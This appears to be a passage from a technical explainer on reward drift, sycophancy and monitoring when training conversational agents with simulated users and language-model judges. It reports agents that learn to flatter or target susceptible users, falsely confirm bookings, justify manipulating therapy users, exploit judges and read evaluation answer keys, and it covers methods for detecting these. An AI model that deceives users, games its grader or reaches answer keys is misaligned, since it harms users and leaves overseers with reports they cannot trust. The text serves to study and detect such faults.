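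Such an agent can already judge who is at fault, so more examples of this would teach it nothing new. To repair it, Zhang and colleagues suggest shifting the threshold, for example by changing the mix of users or adding users who reward being challenged. They also tried penalising endorsement in the reward, but the results varied so much between runs that they don't recommend it.

### Why one agent targets and another averages

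Suppose two kinds of user have behaved badly and ask the agent about it. Their moods at the end, on a scale from 0 to 1, depend on the reply as follows.

| | The agent endorses | The agent challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Validation-seeker | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Other user | 0.5 | 0.6 |

If a quarter of the users are validation-seekers, an agent that challenges everyone earns 0.525 on average, one that endorses everyone earns 0.60, and one that endorses only the validation-seekers earns 0.675. An agent that can tell the users apart therefore earns the most by targeting the validation-seekers. An agent that can't tell them apart earns more by endorsing everyone than by challenging everyone, even though three quarters of the users would have preferred a challenge.

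In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell call this problem hidden context. Preference learning assumes that the model receives all the information people base their judgements on. If some is missing, such as what each person wanted, the model learns a kind of average over people. For a reward model trained on comparisons, this average is a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points according to how many others each voter ranks below it. They propose a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each reply. If half the users would give a reply 9 and the other half 3, the distribution shows the disagreement that a single average of 6 would hide.

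The theory of hidden context doesn't specify how an averaging agent will behave, but a simple extension of the example explains the lower threshold. Let x be the amount by which endorsement raises an ordinary user's score. It is positive if she was blameless and negative if she was clearly at fault. A validation-seeker's score rises by a fixed amount g either way. If a share q of the users are validation-seekers, endorsing pays on average when

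(1 − q)x + qg > 0, or x > −gq / (1 − q).

The threshold is zero when no users are validation-seekers. If g is 0.5, it falls to −0.17 when a quarter of users are validation-seekers and to −0.5 when half are. The agent's decision still depends on x, so it endorses blameless users more readily than those at fault.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how much agreement changes in training. Let p be the probability that the starting model agrees with a mistaken user, and let the reward gap be the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting her. When the KL penalty has a large weight β, so that optimisation is weak,

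change in agreement ≈ p(1 − p) × reward gap / β.

In the example above, the gap is 0.60 − 0.525 = 0.075. With p at 0.34 and β at 0.2, agreement rises by about 8 points. The gap for a mixture of users is the average of their separate gaps, so it grows linearly with the share of validation-seekers. This fits the fairly steady rise Zhang and colleagues measured.

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero if the starting model nearly always corrects the user. One light round of training will therefore hardly shift a model that is certain of a fact, but it can much more easily shift one that already sides with a third of the people at fault. Repeated rounds can still change a model that starts near zero. Williams and colleagues started with an agent that almost never lied about bookings, and it lied more often after a few rounds of training on the highest-rated conversations.

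The average gap can be misleading under stronger optimisation. Shapira and colleagues show that a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high rewards can increase agreement even if corrections score better on average. They prove a similar result for choosing the best of n replies. The pressure test described earlier should therefore reveal this tendency before training, as long as its tasks include users who are wrong and don't want to be corrected.

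Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the agent's behavior depends on whether it can see the user's goal by stating that goal during training, either in the agent's instructions or in the user's first message. The agent then endorsed at least 96% of posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. It endorsed at-fault posters with other goals less often than the untrained model did. In the original version, the user's goal could be inferred from the opening message with only 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The agent also rarely challenged users, so it had little chance to discover which of them would have welcomed it.

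The two experiments are consistent. Williams and colleagues' agent targeted users accurately when it had a memory of them, and partly when it had only subtle clues. An agent in RLVER has even fewer clues, and averages across users. It is unclear whether the clue has to be meaningful. Favourite colours were enough for Williams and colleagues, but an arbitrary tag did not lead to targeting in the one run where Zhang and colleagues tried it, and that run was unusual in other ways.

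Hiding customers' profiles from the agent therefore doesn't solve the problem. It keeps the agent from singling out susceptible customers, but everyone may then get some of the flattery, including those who asked for the truth. Revealing the profiles protects the other customers but lets the agent single out the susceptible ones. As long as some simulated users reward bad replies, hiding or revealing profiles only changes which customers receive those replies.

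### Tests that miss the change

Neither change was easy to detect with standard tests. Williams and colleagues ran their agents on two benchmarks of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or please them at the expense of accuracy, and one of toxic language. On all three, the agent that lied about bookings had the same scores as before training, to two decimal places. The therapy agent trained with 2% susceptible users also looked normal, because the benchmarks contained none of the cues that set off its harmful replies. Mixing safety data into the training made the therapy agent score better than the original model. Its score on the sycophancy benchmark that uses quiz questions improved from 0.14 to 0.06, and its toxicity score fell from 0.12 to 0.04, but the harm in therapy conversations hardly changed.

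Asking an agent to explain itself may not help either. In the 2024 version of their paper, Williams and colleagues had an agent trained on therapy conversations write out its reasoning before replying, although its training had not included written reasoning. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. It quite often showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive users, supposedly for their own benefit, and rarely gave a harmful motive without appealing to their well-being. Williams and colleagues caution that such text may not reflect how the model arrives at a reply.

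Benchmarks also failed to reveal the change in Zhang and colleagues' Qwen agents. On a standard sycophancy test, the agents scored within about four points of the untrained model, and their scores on a test of emotional intelligence were unrelated to the share of validation-seekers. A third measure counted warm replies as validating even if they named the poster's fault. The change did appear on a test that separated people at fault from people who were not and included requests for honesty. An equivalent test for a booking agent would compare conversations in which the tool works with conversations in which it fails, and repeat each one with different customer profiles.

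Zhang and colleagues applied their test to published models that other groups had trained for empathy. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of the six usable models endorsed them more often than their own starting models did. The increase was 3 to 6 points for an RLVER model trained with GRPO, while endorsement by Kardia-R1 rose from 30% to 64%. Zhang and colleagues had predicted the effect for the RLVER model and for MINT-4B, which had learned from a third party's ratings of empathy, but only the RLVER model showed it under both judges. The published models also differ from their starting models in data and training method, so the comparison can't show that the mix of users caused the increase.

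The controlled experiment is also limited to one family of simulated users, and its result depends on how strongly they reward validation. Runs with the same settings differed considerably. For posters who asked for honesty, one run with 24.6% validation-seekers raised endorsement by 13.4 points, while one of the runs with 50% raised it by only 10.6 points. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the 50% condition with Llama-3.1-8B, endorsement rose by about 20 points, but it also rose by 6 points in a run with no validation-seekers. Nobody has yet tested whether real users shift an agent's threshold in this way.

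A separate audit, *Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026), tested RLVER's models in 480 conversations with difficult simulated users, who manipulated the agent, became increasingly upset or demanded unconditional approval. The version trained with PPO and private thoughts scored 0.963, against 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size, and detected users' hidden intentions 47% more often. S K and colleagues conclude that training improved the agent's responses without measurably improving how well it tracked users' emotions, and they limit this finding to the simulated users they tested. They did not measure whether the agent sided with people who were in the wrong, so its high score is compatible with the lower threshold that Zhang and colleagues found.

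## Keeping the reward stable over several training rounds

Most of the experiments described so far trained an agent against a fixed grader. Developers who train an agent for months rarely keep one grader throughout. They retrain the reward model, switch to a newer judge or add new kinds of simulated customer, and the agent itself changes in every round. An average rating of 8 in the fifth round may therefore indicate better or worse service than an 8 in the first. Reward drift is this change between rounds in the quality that a given score indicates.

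### Causes of drift

Drift can occur even if nobody changes the grader, because training leads the agent to write replies unlike those the grader was trained or tested on. The resulting errors don't always favour the agent. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a judge's scores with an answer key for all 25,600 answers that a small agent gave during training. The judge estimated the probability that each answer was correct, and its average estimate never exceeded the agent's true accuracy. A conventional judge built on the same model also scored too low and was about twice as far off. Satisfaction ratings have no answer key, so a developer can't check them this easily.

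Replacing the judge or editing its prompt can shift every score at once. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had judges score summaries from 0 to 1 on four criteria. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the average scores by 0.03 to 0.07. Telling the original model to be stricter lowered them by 0.10 to 0.23, so a new prompt can change scores more than a new model does. A company that sells access to a judge may also update it without notice.

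Changes to the simulated user have similar effects. *EAU* (2026) uses a supervising model to revise the simulated user while the agent trains, because simulators may give unreliable rewards or leak answers. A revision that fixes a fault may also change what a rating of 8 means.

Retraining a reward model only on the agent's latest replies can leave it unable to judge features that all those replies share. Suppose the booking agent now opens every reply with a compliment. Anything two compared replies share cancels out in the Bradley–Terry formula, so comparing these replies doesn't show whether customers like compliments. The retrained model could reward compliments heavily or not at all.

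The average score can also change because the mix of users changes. *SEAD* (2026), a training method for service agents, selects simulated users with whom the agent succeeds about half the time, so the users get harder as the agent improves. Suppose 80% of customers are easy and give the booking agent an 8, while the other 20% are demanding and give it a 5, for an average of 7.4. If both ratings then rise by half a point but only 40% of the next round's customers are easy, the average falls to 6.7. Keeping the first round's 80/20 weighting gives 7.9, which shows the half-point improvement.

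Finally, scores can cluster near the top of the scale. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, all the agents, including those whose gold scores had fallen, eventually received almost the highest possible reward from their training judges. Once nearly every conversation gets a 9 or a 10, the score no longer separates good agents from bad ones, and GRPO has little to learn from except noise.

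### Four rounds with a retrained reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's comparisons of replies and optimises a language model against it. In iterated RLHF, developers collect new comparisons of the latest language model's replies, retrain the reward model and optimise again, so the new reward model is trained on the kind of reply the language model currently produces.

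Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how well this works over four rounds. Their agent was a small open model, Pythia, with 410 million parameters, which they first trained to imitate example answers. In each round, the agent wrote two replies to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters chose the better one in place of a person. They then trained a new reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, on these choices and optimised the agent against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. They repeated most settings with eight random seeds and one with four.

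After the first round, a developer has to decide which comparisons to keep, which reward models to use and where to restart the agent.

| Choice | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for training the reward model | The latest round's; a sample from all rounds, no larger than one round's; all rounds pooled | Pooling was best; the sample did slightly better than the latest round alone |
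| Reward used to train the agent | The latest reward model; the mean or minimum of all reward models so far; one model with their averaged parameters | Little difference with 70 million parameters; the mean and minimum came close to pooling with 160 million |
| Starting point for the agent | The original model; the previous round's agent; a mixture of the two | The original model was most robust |

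In the first round, the agent's gold score fell below zero once its KL distance exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, agents that restarted from the original model still had positive gold scores at that distance, regardless of which comparisons the reward model was trained on. Pooling comparisons across rounds helped most clearly between 50 and 200 nats.

Some of this advantage probably comes from the amount of data, since by the fourth round the pooled set had 4,000 comparisons and the alternatives had 1,000. Wolf and colleagues link the result to Gao and colleagues' finding that more data reduces over-optimisation. The sample had the variety of the pooled set without its size, and was only slightly better than the latest round's data. Old comparisons are still worth keeping because they have already been collected, but the experiment doesn't show that they are better than an equal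 number of new ones.

The starting point had a larger effect. Agents that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Agents that restarted from the original model improved in every round, even though their reward models also learned from sampled data. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to prolonged optimisation, which had made the agents' replies less varied. If an agent always answers in the same way, even a better reward model has few alternatives to reinforce.

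They also tried a compromise, setting the parameters at the start of each round to

new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previous agent,

where η is between 0 and 1. This improved the average result from round to round, but did not rescue the runs that had over-optimised most. Restarting from the original model discards a round's useful learning along with its exploits. The developer keeps the comparisons, however, so the next reward model can still penalise those exploits.

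Gains flattened after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues relate this to the theory of performative prediction, which studies models whose predictions affect the outcomes they predict. A reward model is performatively stable if optimising an agent against it, collecting new comparisons and retraining would reproduce it. Repeated retraining converges on such a model under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the agent's replies. PPO doesn't guarantee this, so more rounds might not remove the remaining over-optimisation.

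Experiments like this are good for comparing training choices, because a gold model can score thousands of replies and repeated runs show which differences are due to chance. They are less informative about conversations, because each of Wolf and colleagues' agents answered a single instruction and so its behaviour never affected what the user wrote next. In a conversation, if a booking agent stops asking about allergies, users stop mentioning them, and the next round's comparisons will contain fewer cases where a reward model could learn that the question matters. A model with 410 million parameters is also unlikely to find every exploit that a much larger one could.

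The biggest difference is that the gold model's choices were correct by definition, so new comparisons could correct the reward model's mistakes. New ratings didn't help in the repeated KTO training described in the previous section, because simulated users who couldn't see the booking tool kept rewarding false confirmations. Pooling several rounds of such ratings would only give a reward model more examples of false confirmations being rated highly. Iterated training can fix mistakes a reward model makes in learning from its raters, but not mistakes in the ratings themselves.

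### Graders that learn alongside the agent

Weizhe Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained a self-rewarding language model, which grades its own answers instead of relying on a separate grader. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, scored them, and learned to prefer the highest-scored answer to the lowest-scored one. Training the model therefore also changed the grader. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) object that this risks reinforcing the grader's biases, since its scores determine what it learns next.

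The training signal can also weaken. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found that the preferred and rejected answers become more alike over time. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, so the changes almost cancel when the two are nearly identical.

A worse outcome is that the model rates its own answers more highly without becoming more accurate. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without an answer key. It had to answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds of training, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but only 20% were correct, down from 21%. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's scores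 hardly changed.

Zhou also tested whether the judge had simply become more lenient. On a subset of the problems, a frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers the agent gave before training and 89% of those it gave after one round. The agent had therefore learned to make mistakes that the original judge was more likely to accept. Freezing the judge during training would not have removed this incentive.

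The share of answers a judge accepts is

accuracy × share of correct answers accepted + (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted.

It can therefore exceed the true accuracy by at most 1 − accuracy. When the model could write out its reasoning, it started at 84% accuracy on a related test, and the gap after training was only 9 points. By the same reasoning, the more often a booking agent's tool fails, the more opportunities the agent has to gain from false confirmations.

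Rewarding an agent for agreeing with itself has a similar weakness. If an agent answers a question many times and earns a reward for giving its most common answer, that answer becomes more common whether or not it is right. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) lists several recent reports of agents converging on their initial majority answer in this way.

Updating the reward model works better when the corrections don't come from its own scores. In J-Zero, one model writes increasingly hard tasks, an agent answers them, and a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters scores the answers. Chu and colleagues train the reward model on pairs of answers, inferring which answer is better from how each was produced. The reward model learns to prefer the agent's answer to the task-writer's, because only the agent has been trained to answer well, and to prefer an answer assembled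 from solutions to smaller subtasks to one written in a single attempt.

The 4-billion-parameter agent improved through all ten rounds. With a frozen reward model, it kept pace for about three rounds and then levelled off.

| Average benchmark score | Before training | Frozen reward model | Updated reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with checkable answers | 44.9 | 52.7 | 54.4 |
| Open-ended tasks | 9.6 | 16.4 | 20.8 |

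The advantage is smaller on tasks with checkable answers, but it is easier to interpret there. Language models score the open-ended benchmarks, and they may give high scores to the same kinds of responses as the reward model does.

Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 check the assumed order of the pairs. In the first round, it preferred the assembled answer only 21% of the time, so most of those labels were probably wrong. That figure was above half from the fourth round on and later reached 70% to 80%. The other kind of pair was more reliable early on, with agreement starting at 88% and falling to about 66%. A developer using this method should check the labels in every round, because their accuracy changes as the agent does.

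For a booking agent, the developer could take an honest report of a tool error, write a version that falsely says the booking was made, and label the honest one as better. J-Zero did not test pairs like this, but the label would not depend on how pleased the customer was.

*Cooper* (2025) gives a clearer example of an updated reward model preventing a collapse in accuracy. With a fixed reward model, an agent's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, just as its training reward jumped to nearly the maximum. When the reward model learned along with the agent, the reward stayed around half the maximum and accuracy ended at 58%, hardly above the earlier peak.

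People can also supply the corrections. *VeriFine* (2026) trained a model to reason about driving and revised its judge over three rounds. Human experts settled disagreements about the scoring, according to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026). The judge's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.85, and the agent's score from a separate, fixed evaluator rose from 60.6 to 71.6. The same paper also describes a robot experiment in which researchers refitted the reward model to the robot's own attempts between rounds. On two tasks, success rose from 64% to 84% and from 60% to 86%, which was 8 to 12 points better than with a fixed reward model. But the paper warns that repeatedly revising a reward without an independent reference can magnify its errors.

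Training the simulated user together with the agent carries a different risk, which is that the two models can adapt to each other's habits. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) uses this approach to give a health coach increasingly challenging clients. *IB-RL* (2026) trained a sales agent together with a simulated customer, and success meant that the customer agreed to add the seller as a contact. The agent's success with a separate, fixed customer rose early in training and then declined. Two people who read 200 of the conversations each agreed with the simulator's record of success 92% of the time, so the measure seems sound. The decline occurred because the agent had adapted to a training partner unlike any other customer.

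The same paper found this in a bargaining game, where agents reached a deal 97% of the time with co-trained partners but only 71% with copies of themselves. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also warns that an agent and a grader that adapt together can settle into a new, better-hidden form of reward hacking. A developer who updates the grader or the simulated user therefore needs to keep something fixed for comparison.

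### The anchor set

An anchor set is a fixed collection of conversations that the developer scores again in each round. The conversations don't change, so if their scores do, the grader must have changed (apart from random variation between repeated scorings). Suppose a developer updates the judge between two rounds and sees these averages:

| Conversations | Old judge | Updated judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
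| The current agent's, in each round | 7.0 | 7.6 | +0.6 |
| The same 200 old conversations | 6.2 | 6.9 | +0.7 |

The corrected change is

(7.6 − 7.0) − (6.9 − 6.2) = −0.1.

The agent seemed to improve by 0.6 points, but correcting for the more generous judge turns that gain into a change of −0.1. This drop is too small to show that the agent got worse. If the changes in the 200 individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, their average has a standard error of about 0.11, so the true change could be zero.

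The correction assumes that the judge's scores shifted equally on old and new replies, so the previous agent's conversations, which averaged 7.0, would average 7.7 under the updated judge. The developer can measure that average by having the updated judge score a random sample of those conversations. If they average 7.5, the updated judge rates the new agent 0.1 points higher than the old one. A permanent anchor set is still useful for comparing rounds that are far apart.

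*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested the assumption by replacing three open judges with newer models from the same families. The judges scored 48 anchors and a larger pool, all machine-learning research proposals. The assumption held fairly well for Qwen, whose newer version was more lenient by 0.31 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.33 on the pool. The newer Gemma was stricter by 0.30 on the anchors but by only 0.11 on the pool, a difference that could be due to chance.

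This small average combined large shifts in opposite directions. The newer Gemma scored the weakest third of the pool 0.80 standard deviations lower than its predecessor had, and the strongest third 0.43 higher. If all the anchors came from an early, weak agent and the current agent wrote strong replies, the correction would overstate the agent's improvement by 1.23 standard deviations. The newer Gemma was also much better at telling sound anchors from flawed ones, so switching to a better judge can violate the assumption too.

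The third replacement, a newer Mistral model, shows why checking the average isn't enough. It gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each one. Zhang and Yang therefore recommend about 200 scorings of anchors before a new judge goes into use. A judge that gives most items the same score should not be used. If the new judge ranks items differently, by more than the old judge's scores varied when it scored the same items again, the developer should rescore the old items. If only the average has moved, an adjustment is enough.

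These differences affect training as well as reporting. Without a cap or threshold, shifting every score by the same amount does not change GRPO's updates, but a judge that ranks attempts at the same task differently will train a different agent. Zhang and Yang's results come from research proposals, and the Mistral model did not collapse in this way on code reviews, so developers should test a new judge on conversations like their own.

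The anchor set also has to be large enough. Li simulated a stream of scores in which the judge changed partway through. With 50 anchors and one re-scored after every twenty items, the method detected the switch to the slightly more lenient Gemini model in 7% of runs. With 200 anchors and one re-scored after every five items, it detected the switch in every run on assistant replies and in 83% of runs on summaries.

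Frequent checks need a test that allows for repeated looks, because an ordinary significance test, repeated after each new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of Li's runs on assistant replies in which nothing had changed. Li's method keeps a running total that starts at 1. After scoring an anchor, the program multiplies the total by

1 + λ(g₀ − g),

where g is the gap between the judge's score and a person's score for that anchor, g₀ is the average gap at the start, and λ is a stake chosen from earlier results. This total grows if the judge becomes stricter, and a second total with the sign reversed grows if it becomes more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, the average multiplier is 1, and the chance that a given total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Li used five criteria and two directions, which limits the overall chance of a false alarm to 10%. The actual rate was 3%.

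The developer must keep the anchors out of the reward model's training data, even when pooling everything else. Otherwise the model may learn the anchors' scores and seem stable on them while its other scores drift. The anchors should also include every kind of conversation that matters. If an early booking agent never made false confirmations, anchors drawn only from its conversations can't show that a new judge penalizes false confirmations less than the old one did.

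Even well-chosen anchors can't show whether the judge is right about kinds of replies that appeared only after the anchors were chosen. To check this, the developer needs new ratings in each round from people who can see what the booking tool did. Suppose that last round, people gave a sample of conversations an average of 6.8 and the judge gave them 7.0. This round, people give a sample of the new agent's conversations 6.5 and the updated judge gives them 7.6. The gap between the judge and people has grown by 0.9, from 0.2 to 1.1. The shift measured on the anchors accounts for 0.7 of that increase, and the other 0.2 may come from new replies that the judge overrates.

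With 200 rated conversations per round and a standard deviation of 1.5 in the individual gaps, the increase has a standard error of 0.15. This sample is large enough to show that the judge's scores have drifted from people's ratings, but not to confirm the extra 0.2. People's standards can also drift, so each batch should include a few dozen old conversations for them to rate again.

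## Noticing during training that score and quality have parted

The comparisons in the previous section happen between rounds, but an agent can start to get worse mid-run. Developers can't detect this from the average reward, which often keeps rising after quality has peaked. They need other measures, and must keep these out of the reward because an agent can learn to exploit any measure it trains on.

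The developer can save a copy of the agent, called a checkpoint, about every 20 training steps and have each checkpoint attempt the same 200 tasks, none of which appear in training. If individual scores vary as much as in the anchor-set example, the average change in score between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 0.11, so a drop of 0.3 points is unlikely to be chance. Over many checkpoints, a drop that large will occasionally occur by chance, so the developer should check whether it persists at the next one.

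### A second judge

A second judge, from a different model family than the training grader, can score each checkpoint's conversations. Suppose the training grader's average rises steadily from 7.0 to 8.2, while the second judge's rises from 6.8 to 7.4 and then drops back to 7.0. The agent has probably begun to exploit something that only the training grader rewards.

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports a reassuring result. An automatic method used scores from language-model judges to improve the instructions of an agent that searches for information and cites its sources. Claude Opus 4.8 then rescored the results on 12 new tasks to check whether a shared provider had inflated the scores. The gain was 0.069 on the original judges' scores and 0.129 on Claude's. Where the two model families disagreed on individual citations, the original judge was more lenient.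 However, 12 tasks is a small sample, and rewriting instructions probably gives an agent fewer ways to exploit a judge than reinforcement learning does.

A second judge can't expose a weakness it shares with the first. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites evidence that models from different developers make increasingly similar mistakes. In its own experiments, when judges underrated a kind of correct answer, the trained model learned to refuse to give it, even though it had the knowledge to do so. Using a jury of several judges had the same effect. For example, if both judges underrate an agent's correct refusals of customer requests, neither judge's scores will fall as those refusals disappear.

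The developer also has to check the second judge against human labels on more than a handful of cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers adjusted its instructions until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 software projects. On all 54 projects, it agreed 51.9% of the time.

### A second customer and a spare outcome check

A second judge scores only conversations that the agent held with the training simulator, so it can't show whether the agent depends on that simulator's habits. Testing for this requires running each checkpoint with a customer played by another model. In the LOGIGEN experiment, Zeng and colleagues did this and found that the agent trained with a predictable customer was getting worse, even though its results with that customer stayed high.

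The trend in the gap between the two success rates is more informative than its size, because one simulated customer may be harder to serve than another. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time with the customer it was trained on and 68% with the second, the 12-point gap may reflect only that difference in difficulty. If the rates later become 88% and 62%, the gap has grown to 26 points and success with the second customer has fallen. With 200 tasks, a success rate near 70% has a standard error of about 3 points. This test takes more computation than a second judge because it needs new conversations, and it can't detect behavior that raises scores with both customers, such as a false confirmation.

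An outcome check catches false confirmations if it compares what the agent claimed with what the tool did. If the reward already includes a check of the final database, the developer needs a different check for monitoring. For the booking agent, a program could count how often the agent gave a confirmation number that the tool never returned, or changed a booking before the customer had agreed. These checks don't depend on a model's judgment, which can fail under training even when the model only has to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning easily exploited model judges that graded mathematics without worked examples.

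The agent must not be able to read the expected result. In early runs described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents could open files in folders that held the output of previous evaluations, and some found the answer key. An outcome check also doesn't measure the agent's manner or cover conversations that leave no record.

### Ties and word counts

Some signs are easy to track because a program can compute them for every training conversation. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) defines two that show whether the grader still gives different replies different rewards. The tie rate is the share of pairs within a group that receive the same reward, and the uniformity rate is the share of groups in which every attempt receives the same reward. Rewards of 9, 9, 5 and 4 contain one tied pair out of six, a tie rate of 17%. Rewards of 10, 10, 10 and 9 contain three, a rate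 of 50%. A rising tie rate shows that the grader is running out of room on its scale to distinguish the attempts. Even when the rate is low, the grader may be ranking them incorrectly.

Counting simple behaviours can reveal how the agent is raising its score. Useful measures include the length of replies, the number of questions, and how often the agent praises, apologises or says goodbye. Tracking length could have flagged the problem in Gandhi and colleagues' models, and counting "bye" could have flagged it in Han and colleagues' chatbot.

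OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how counting words helped reveal a fault in a reward. After the company launched GPT-5.1, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed some odd metaphors asked colleagues to count them. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. This seemed harmless, but goblins became even more common after GPT-5.4, and OpenAI split the count by the personality that users had selected. A playful setting called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of all the other settings combined.

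OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned a goblin or gremlin with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions grew at nearly the same relative rate without them, so a habit can spread beyond the users whose conversations rewarded it.

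The same comparison works for any feature that a program can recognise:

uplift = average reward of attempts with the feature − average reward of attempts without it, at the same task.

GRPO is likely to strengthen habits with a positive uplift, and measuring uplift may reveal them before they become common. If the booking agent's attempts with a compliment earn 0.4 points more than those without, the compliment may be raising the score, or the agent may tend to compliment users when it has also done the task well. Deleting the compliments and rescoring the conversations distinguishes these explanations.

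Counting works only for behaviour that someone has thought to count. No drop in a test score or jump in a training metric had revealed the goblins, and GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. A program can widen the search by comparing how often every word and phrase appears in each checkpoint's outputs with how often it appears in the starting model's. It will still miss harm that has no particular wording, such as failing to mention a risk.

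### Why averages hide targeting

When Williams and colleagues' agent learned to target the 2% of users who were susceptible, the average rating across all users rose from 6.75 to 7.09, which looks like a modest general improvement.

Suppose instead that well-informed people rate the conversations, and that their rating of how the agent treats susceptible users falls from 7 to 2. The average over all users falls by only 0.1 points, which is about the standard error with 200 conversations. Splitting the results by type of user makes the five-point fall visible.

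Reading a random sample has a similar weakness. If a share p of conversations is affected, the chance that a sample of n contains none is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 2% of conversations are affected, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 300 has about a 0.2% chance. Even 300 may not be enough, because whoever reads the sample must also recognise the harm. A reply that omits a danger may look like good service, so it is harder to spot than one that encourages someone to shout at his staff.

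| Share of affected conversations that the reader recognises | Chance of noticing none in 100 | Chance of noticing none in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13% | 0.2% |
| Half | 37% | 5% |
| A fifth | 67% | 30% |

Affected groups can also be much smaller than 2%. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or about 560,000 people. A random sample of 300 users would include none of them 81% of the time. The sample would need about 4,300 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

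Sampling conversations by user type is far more efficient than sampling at random. Suppose there are ten types of simulated user, and the agent harms one type, which makes up 2% of the total, in half of its conversations. If a reader recognises half of the harmful conversations, reading 300 at random will miss the problem entirely 22% of the time. Reading 30 of each type takes the same work and will miss it only 0.02% of the time. The developer wrote the simulated users' profiles, so sorting their conversations by type is easy. Such a sample overrepresents rare types, so the developer has to weight the results to estimate an overall rate. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* similarly cautions that error rates on tests built around difficult cases don't represent average traffic.

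The conversations should come from the training distribution, with the same profiles, memories and tool failures that the agent meets in training. The standard benchmarks that Williams and colleagues ran missed the harm because they lacked the cues that triggered it. The developer can also give the agent the same request with two different profiles and have a reader compare the replies. Each reply might look acceptable alone, but a difference that the request doesn't justify suggests targeting. This method won't detect targeting based on a trait that the profiles don't record, so the developer should also read some of the highest-scoring conversations, regardless of user type.

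### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update had done well in tests but made the model markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI published two accounts within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* briefly attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training and tests in more detail.

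OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, changed how memory worked and used fresher data. Before release, the model generally did well on fixed sets of test prompts, and the small number of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. No test required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released it.

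The A/B test was a weak safeguard against this fault because OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new signal rewarded. A flattering model could therefore do well both in training and in the test.

The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

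We know from OpenAI's accounts that it added the thumbs signal, that its tests failed to stop the release, and that the released model was too agreeable. OpenAI inferred the cause and calls its explanation an "early assessment". It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI could have tested its explanation by training the same update without the thumbs signal, but it reports no such run in either account. The experiments on flattery described earlier make the explanation plausible, but OpenAI made several changes at once, and any of them could have contributed.

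OpenAI announced that behaviour problems, including deception and personality issues, could now block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction, and in some cases run an early trial with volunteers.

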